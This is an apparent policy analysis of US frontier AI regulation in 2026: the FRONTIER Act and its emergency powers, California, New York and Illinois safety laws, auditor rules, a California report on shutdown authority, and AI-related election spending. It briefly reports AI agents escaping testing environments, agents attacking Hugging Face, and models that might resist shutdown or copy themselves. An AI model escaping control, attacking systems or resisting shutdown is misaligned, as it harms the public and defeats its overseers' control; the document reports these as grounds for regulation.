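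The bill's standard for adequate mitigation is also open to criticism, because mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expects a model to cure diseases or greatly increase economic growth could accept a considerable chance of disaster, and the people who would bear that risk might not be the ones who benefit.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted this model of verification, welcomed the July bill and thanked its sponsors for "incorporating substantive improvements from across the field". Fathom was promoting the model before the bill existed, and the bill contains it, which is consistent with Fathom having influenced the text but does not prove it. By the time the bill appeared, Illinois's legislature had passed its own audit requirement and Virginia had considered a licensing scheme close to the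 federal one, so the sponsors could have taken the idea from a state. Fathom also works with state policymakers, so it could have influenced the bill indirectly.

#### Emergency powers

The June draft gave no federal official a specific power to stop a dangerous model. The July bill gives one to the secretary of commerce, who can restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. It would work as follows:

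1. A licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary does not have to wait for such a referral.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
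4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a weapon, a crime such as a cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. An emergency order also requires the risk to be present or impending. Fathom objected that the government needed ways to make companies close gaps earlier. The objection is reasonable when testing reveals a serious weakness in a model months before anyone could exploit it. But a lower threshold would give one political appointee more power over which models Americans can use.

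#### Whistleblowers and self-improvement

The June draft would have let employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law recover their jobs and twice their lost pay. The July bill left this out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill, calls the omission odd, because the bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. The bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee for using the channel.

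No public explanation establishes why the protection was dropped. AI companies may have objected to it, or the reason may have been procedural. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the original draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills according to the committees' responsibilities. An employment provision could have slowed the safety bill's passage.

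Both summer texts contained general rules that could apply to some work on recursive self-improvement. For instance, safety frameworks had to cover how developers used models internally, which would include using a model to build its successor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the November version adds specific disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Without the full text, it is hard to know what would trigger an audit, which could matter a great deal now that most developers use AI to write code.

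### The September letter

On 16 September, between the second and third versions, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included safety groups such as Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also signed. The letter thus had broader support than the one three safety groups sent to the European Council in November.

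The letter's three main demands were that the government, not companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluation of advanced models and their development be mandatory, and that states be allowed to set stricter rules than federal law. The signatories also listed whistleblower protection among several other measures that deserved attention.

The November revision contains something on all three of the letter's demands, but that overstates the letter's success, because the July bill already required audits and directed Commerce to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The clearest change is the floor, and the audits of recursive self-improvement are a possible second. The letter asked for evaluation of "AI development", which could include self-improvement, but it did not specifically ask for a rule on self-improvement.

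The letter also went to the Senate, while the revised bill belongs to Trahan, a member of the House. She could already have learned what the letter's organisers wanted from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected in July to the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. This earlier criticism is better evidence of the group's influence than the letter, because it concerned the bill that later changed.

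Safety and policy groups judged the summer texts differently. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who works for the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Nine organisations praised the July bill in a release from Trahan's office. A sponsor could therefore have kept preemption and still claimed some support from people concerned about AI risk.

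### Incidents, elections or lobbying?

The summer's AI incidents are one alternative explanation for the floor. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the July bill with a statement about an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, one of the bill's supporters, said in a later release from her office that the sponsors were clearly "watching the same news as the rest of us".

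The incidents probably made legislators keener to regulate, but legislators can respond to a dangerous escape with strict federal rules that also displace state ones, as the July bill roughly did. Its sponsors introduced it only days after the disclosure, and its detailed procedure for emergency orders suggests that they had written much of it beforehand, so its text does not reliably show how they reacted. Further incidents emerged in September, and the letter cited the whole series as a reason for binding rules.

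The midterm result fits the timing of the floor better. While Republicans controlled the House, Trahan had little chance of passing a bill without a partner such as Obernolte, and preemption was a Republican priority. She published the floor 16 days after the election. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. If preemption was a concession, the election probably freed Trahan to drop it.

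It does not explain why she chose a floor. Democrats could have kept the narrower July clause, which some supporters of frontier regulation had accepted. They had heard objections to preemption from many groups since June. Tech Times reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the first draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

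A floor also has some Republican support. On the same day as Trahan's summary, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah joined two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which also lets states go further. Maloy said it left room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". In February a White House letter had helped to stop a Republican's AI safety bill in her state. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association called for a national framework that preserves state authority three days after the two House announcements. The governors had agreed across party lines, but their statement came too late to have influenced either text.

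Company lobbying is a poor explanation for the floor, because the revision moved away from the positions of both Anthropic and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Anthropic has called for stricter federal regulation, but the draft bill it shared privately with members of Congress would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The association wants one national rulebook.

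Company influence is more plausible elsewhere in the bill. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act both give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and both use figures of about 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Anthropic published the framework behind its draft in June, before the bill. But the casualty and damage figures also resemble those in state laws, and Anthropic could have copied the 72-hour rule from the FRONTIER Act, since its draft stayed private until November. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order to stop a model, which the developer can then challenge, while Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department ask a judge first.

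Safety groups have a modest claim to have influenced the change on preemption. They asked for a floor before Trahan adopted one, and they probably made it easier for her to present the change as a safety measure. State officials, unions and consumer groups also wanted to protect state laws, so nobody can show that the safety groups were decisive. Because whistleblower protection was a less prominent issue than preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation will have a stronger case that the sponsors used its list of changes if the full text restores that protection.

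### What the White House has done

For much of the first year of Trump's second term, his administration mainly sought to preempt AI safety laws. Bullock dates a change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, as Obernolte and Trahan describe in their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the review takes place before public release and covers national security and cybersecurity.

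Safety organisations had asked governments for years to test models before release, and the order gave them part of that. Mythos explains the order more directly than their lobbying does, since officials had heard the same arguments before April without acting on them. The groups may still have helped by having a policy ready when officials wanted one.

A developer can decline the review, and the order alone does not let outsiders see what the government finds. The September letter's signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. They welcomed voluntary transparency but wrote that companies decided how far it went.

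Thirteen days after the letter, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The external auditor resembles one of the letter's demands, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The letter had asked for mandatory audits because its signatories did not trust companies to police themselves. The accord is therefore not a success for them, even if their criticism encouraged it.

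Trump had said that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. Clayton's appointment gives safety groups an official to approach, but no right to comment on what the force does. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to make rules on safety frameworks, auditors and model changes, and safety groups could submit formal comments on those rules.

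### The defence bill and the new Congress

In December 2026 the defence bill was the most promising route to a law before the new Congress. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Office of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, *Scalise's Summer Update*, 2026). Members of both parties were trying to add tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and both Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, supported adding restrictions. Crowell & Moring also thought Congress might act on chip exports before January (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

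Some safety groups favour export controls on chips, but a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive explains the new urgency better than their campaigns do. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal led to demands for stricter controls and investigations of how the administration had approved chip sales. Chip controls would also not meet the safety groups' main requests, because they limit who can buy computing power but do not require an American developer to test a model or report an incident.

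The FRONTIER Act has little time left in this Congress. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining the separate bills. By the end of November, Trahan was still rewriting the safety bill without Obernolte's agreement and had not released its text.

When the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, every bill that has not become law expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again. The bills from the June package that cleared the House Science Committee will lose that progress. The gains safety groups made in the FRONTIER Act will therefore last only as long as Trahan chooses to keep them. Companies will also get another chance to ask for preemption.

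The SAFE AI Act will be a competing option. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes plans for mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The bill also has a Republican sponsor, which Trahan's revision lacked in November. Beyer said the three members were still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders" on the bill's wording. Safety groups therefore have access at the stage when a text is easiest to change, though Beyer did not name whom he was consulting.

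Other proposals are more restrictive. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to make AI companies obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. His outline came 11 days after Trahan's summary, so it cannot have influenced her rules on self-improvement, though earlier conversations with Anthropic could have.

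These proposals could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate and help it attract Republicans. They could also divide the Democrats, some of whom may see audits and incident reports as too weak a response to the year's events. Even if every Democrat supported it, a bill with a floor would then need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. It would also need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

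## What has engagement changed in the US states?

The state laws that Trump wants to override are American safety organisations' most concrete results. By early December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on frontier developers, and safety groups had worked on all three. The laws mostly require companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents. Safety groups had wanted the laws to do more, and in California and New York they made substantial concessions to get the governor's signature.

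### Sponsoring a bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author". The "sponsor" is an outside person or organisation that proposed the bill or helped develop it. A sponsor usually brings the author an idea or a rough draft, which the legislature's lawyers turn into legal text. The sponsor's staff then testify at committee hearings, collect letters of support and negotiate amendments with opponents. The author decides which amendments to accept, although a committee can demand changes before approving the bill.

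In California, committee staff normally name a bill's sponsor in their published analysis. This provides better evidence of access than is available in Brussels or Washington, where researchers often have to work out who spoke to the drafters. It is still hard to tell how much the sponsor influenced the final text, because the sponsor has no vote and the legislator who introduced the bill may have wanted the same things.

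In New York and Illinois, "sponsor" means a legislator, so a non-profit can do much the same work but without the formal title. New York also has an extra round of bargaining after the vote, since the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. A California governor has to accept or reject the text that passed, so the bargaining there mostly happens before the vote.

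### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, took SB 1047 through both chambers in 2024. Its co-sponsors were Encode, Economic Security Action California (which campaigns against concentrated economic power) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch", and would have clarified their legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

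Several of the largest developers opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, who argued that liability would stifle small technology companies. Some opponents also claimed that developers could go to prison if others misused their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. The objection to the shutdown requirement had more substance, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. A strict duty could therefore have discouraged open release.

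Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He then asked a group of experts to propose a workable alternative.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, co-led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who now runs global affairs at Anthropic. They took comments from more than 60 experts and published a 53-page report in June 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Although Li had opposed the bill, the group warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and supported independent evaluation.

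The California governor's report said almost nothing about liability. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) compared the exercise to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies and predicted that it would stall liability bills until at least 2026. The comparison is harsh, since the report quickly led to a law, although that law did not cover liability.

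### What SB 53 gave up

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had sponsored his previous bill, also sponsored this one, joined by the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety laws. In July Wiener added transparency requirements. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office credited the governor's working group for them.

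An Assembly committee went further that month with amendments that would require annual outside audits from 2030. The audits were meant to "implement the Working Group's recommendations", according to the committee staff's analysis, published by the California State Assembly. The late start would give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

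| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits | Every year, by an independent assessor | None |
| Liability | Developers liable for mass casualties or damage above $500 million | No new liability for harm; fines for breaking the law itself |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown capability before training begins | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
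| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed fines of $10 million for the worst events, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

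The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel". Most of the companies the law covers already published safety policies, though inconsistently. The law made publication compulsory and allowed the attorney general to punish companies that break their published policies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. Those reports, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests, so safety groups cannot use them to check a company's claims.

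SB 53's weaker reporting duty mattered within a year. The law mainly requires reports of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and advocates complained in September 2026 that this left out incidents like that summer's escapes and hackings. SB 1047 would also have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, so California would probably have had a stronger claim to a report on the attack on Hugging Face, due within three days.

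Credit for SB 53 is difficult to divide between the working group and the bill's sponsors. Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented the law as building on the working group's report, and the timing fits, because the transparency duties entered the bill three weeks after the report came out. But SB 1047 had already required developers to publish safety plans, so the working group may have made one of the sponsors' own ideas acceptable to a governor who had rejected it in a tougher bill. The sponsors have a stronger claim to credit for whistleblower protection, which was in SB 53 from the start.

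The compromise also divided the companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it became law, and Meta and OpenAI responded politely after Newsom signed it. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* notes that trade groups whose members included some of these companies had asked him to veto it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. Safety groups supported the RAISE Act, but the most important negotiations came after the vote, between Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature.

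The version that passed the legislature barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a repeat offence to $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in its financial regulator, so in those respects its law is stronger than California's.

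The audit duty also disappeared, though accounts differ on what it required. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says negotiators "quietly stripped" a requirement similar to Illinois's annual audit after months of heavy influence from industry. The Springfield Business Journal describes only a single audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply.

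Company lobbying is a plausible cause of the changes, because they were made after legislators had approved the text and while companies were pressing the governor. Hochul also had another reason to prefer the approach of SB 53, California's law, which was by then in force or about to be. Matching it would spare developers two different sets of rules. The companies made the same argument, so it is unclear from the final text whether they persuaded her or she had reached that view herself.

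### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's law, SB 315, follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act in most respects but restores a requirement that the other two states had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but private citizens cannot sue.

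The Secure AI Project was among the groups that wanted audits. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*) that companies "grade their own homework". Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments answered concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety organisation affected the text of a bill, but the article does not identify which change answered whose concern.

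OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill mainly requires auditors to check whether a company has followed its own framework. This is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe, for which the lack of standards would be a serious problem. As with the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, a company with a lax framework could still pass.

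The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, but this probably refers to the audits.

The summer's escapes cannot explain this vote, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face several days after Pritzker signed the bill. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have helped. But the other two states had already established most of the law's contents, and the leading developers did not fight the audits, so supporters faced much less resistance than in California in 2024. Persistent work by safety groups explains the Illinois vote better than it explains most of the later changes, though it probably would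 not have been enough without the companies' support.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. It follows the verification model that Fathom promotes. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out any audit needed to comply with state AI law.

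Under the independence rules described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work, have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years.

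Neither law requires companies to commission audits, but one gives them an incentive to do so, because an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required audits and increased developers' liability. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled.

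### Concessions or protection for incumbents?

Safety groups can present OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for these laws as evidence of their own influence on the industry. Critics suspect the companies support laws that suit them. *California's newly signed AI law*, an article about SB 53, argued that the law gave large technology companies what they wanted, because it calls for them to describe how they use standards but doesn't name the standards or require anyone to verify those descriptions.

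One version of the criticism, that regulation protects large companies by burdening smaller rivals, is fairly weak for SB 53 because the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A start-up with $50 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework. A smaller rival would face these costs as it grew, but by then it could probably afford them.

More plausibly, the companies accept mild laws to avoid harsher or conflicting ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told WIRED that the company's policy work now aimed to pass a series of similar state laws. When California enacted SB 53, OpenAI praised it as a path to "harmonization with the federal government". Anthropic supported Illinois's audits but later circulated a federal draft that would override some state rules on outside evaluation. A company can therefore help pass a state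 law and still try to replace it with a federal one.

OpenAI changed its position on annual audits, an important requirement. It opposed SB 1047, which included them, in 2024, but backed them in Illinois's SB 315 two years later. Safety groups kept asking for audits throughout that period. Supporting SB 315 required OpenAI to accept less than SB 1047 would have, because SB 315 has no shutdown duty and no comparable liability for harm. The laws are probably both a concession on audits and a way for the companies to keep the stronger parts of SB 1047 off the agenda. The companies' response to bills that include those parts will be better evidence of their position than their support for SB 315.

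### Bills that failed in Republican-led states

Most state bills on frontier AI fail. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted about a dozen AI safety bills in nine states in 2025, out of 1,102 AI-related bills. Only California and New York enacted an AI safety bill that year.

In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia introduced House Bill 286 for the 2026 session. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. AI safety and child-safety advocates supported it. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leadership in a letter that the bill was "unfixable" and went against the administration's AI agenda. The bill had not passed when the session ended in March. The letter is the best available explanation for its failure, since the bill had a Republican sponsor and Republicans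 had a large majority, but some legislators may have had doubts of their own.

Florida's AI bill of rights failed in the same spring. Republican Governor Ron DeSantis was its main promoter, and safety organisations had a much smaller role than in California. The bill dealt mostly with chatbots, children and consumers, not frontier models. The state Senate passed it, but the House did not take it up in the regular session. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, argued that the federal government should regulate AI.

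The reasons given in both states were more about Washington than about what the bills said. This is discouraging for safety groups, because finding a Republican author or even a Republican governor did not solve the problem. Better evidence about AI risk might not have solved it either, if legislators were mainly unwilling to oppose the president.

### The California report of November 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the ideas he had vetoed. He ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require outside evaluators, verified safety frameworks and a kill switch. He also brought forward some deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year. CalMatters attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the escaped agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Newsom may also run for president in 2028, and Trump had just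 dismissed calls for a slowdown.

Newsom had refused much the same requests from safety groups in 2024, so the incidents explain his change of mind better than the groups' request does. But SB 1047 already contained legal language on audits and shutdown that he could draw on.

According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), four outside experts advised the agencies: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. None came from the organisations that had sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. Newsom released their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

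The report recommends that the state set minimum safety and security standards for all large frontier developers, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. State-licensed evaluators would check compliance throughout training, development and use, and would give regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

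The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, so that companies do not choose their own. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they wanted more work. The recommendation addresses that problem, but this is only weak evidence of METR's influence, because financial auditing has the same well-known problem and Hadfield had worked on licensed private regulators for years.

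Officials could order a shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and the developer had not acted. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger passed and investigate what happened. Companies would also have to test their own shutdown plans, including against a model that resisted or copied itself elsewhere.

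On recursive self-improvement, developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share they used for AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, but the proposal does "not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". *Newsom*, a page by the grassroots campaign AI Special Session, argues that the cap should start now because the danger may become clear too late. One reason to wait is that the state does not yet have the quarterly figures it would need to choose a sensible limit, though regulators would need to act quickly once they had them.

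A cap's effect would depend heavily on how the law defines AI research. Wiblin warns in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies could relabel AI research to stay under the limit. If a company used 30% of its computing power for automated research and the cap was 20%, it could comply on paper by calling a third of that work product testing. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, urges technical experts to help draft the law. He also expects companies to challenge it in court, arguing that it violates free speech or regulates conduct outside California.

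None of this is law. Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development.

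Newsom has little time to get them passed. The lobbying expert Chris Micheli told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats have that many seats, but a few defectors could demand a weaker bill. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority. CalMatters reports that such a law could take effect immediately, but Wiblin's figure of about three months after the session ends matches the state constitution.

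Becerra will therefore probably decide how fast the recommendations move. In September, his campaign promised "firm guardrails" but would not commit to Newsom's proposals, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His list did not include the cap on recursive self-improvement, which Wiblin considers the most important part of the plan. Anthropic's response was narrower than Becerra's. Cuéllar welcomed progress on issues such as independent evaluation, but his published comments did not mention shutdown orders.

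## Have election spending and lawsuits moved US policy?

Governors and legislators decided how strong the state laws would be, so people who want stricter AI rules have reason to care who holds those offices. In 2026 supporters of stricter rules put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections, as did investors and technology executives who wanted lighter rules. Nine days after the vote, four non-profits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more capable models. By early December, neither the spending nor the lawsuit had produced a binding rule.

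### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections. Individuals, companies, unions and non-profits can give to one, but foreign nationals and federal contractors cannot. It can run advertisements telling people whom to vote for, but it may not give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with a candidate's campaign. It must report large purchases to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two and name its donors in regular filings.

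Under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, donors can deduct gifts to charities, but charities may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying. A charity that wants to do more usually sets up a separate "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4), such as the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Donors to these organisations get no deduction, but the organisations can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not their main activity.

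Some non-profits can give to super PACs, which must name the non-profit but usually not its donors, so filings may not show where the money originally came from. Public First Action, a non-profit with several PACs and some funding from Anthropic, does not disclose its donors, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

### Who spent what

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on filings, that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor.

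Three networks want stricter rules. Public First, the largest, generally defends state laws, though its co-founder Brad Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could displace them. Guardrails Alliance spends against candidates whom Leading the Future supports. Tomorrow Together backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres.

| Network | Raised | Spent | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
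| Leading the Future | $125 million by the end of 2025 (own figure) | $28.4 million by 16 October 2026 (filings); at least $54 million by 7 November (press count) | 41 of 48 congressional candidates won |
| Public First | $80 million by the end of June 2026 (own figure) | $20 million by the end of June (filings); over $63 million by 7 November (own figure) | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
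| Guardrails Alliance | $1.65 million in new donations, announced 15 October | $1.2 million by 16 October (filings) | Two candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | No total published | $4 million, announced by 16 October | Its side won all six races |

The mid-October figures come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The November totals and the results for the two largest networks come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

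The two totals for Leading the Future are hard to reconcile. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts its spending on primaries at $27.38 million, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election. Together these come to roughly $37 million, well short of the other total of $54 million. The larger total may include running costs and state races, such as the $2 million or more that the network spent on Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds. An independent tracker cited by Stan counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

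Money raised is also a poor guide to money spent. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, and reported no new donations between July and September. Both sides spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. CNBC reports that the group did so largely because he had pushed for a tougher RAISE Act than the governor eventually signed. Leading the Future supported the weaker final version. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores's behalf, but he finished second to Micah Lasher.

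Bores may have lost because of the attack advertisements, but the result alone cannot show this. He had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so it would be about as reasonable to conclude that $15 million of support did not help. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue did not have to choose Bores. Estimating the advertisements' effect would require something like polls from before and after they ran, or a comparison between similar voters who did and did not see them.

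Leading the Future gained little on policy, since by mid-October Lasher had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First cannot take credit for that, because Lasher had already run on safety, and he published the endorsement after a summer of AI incidents.

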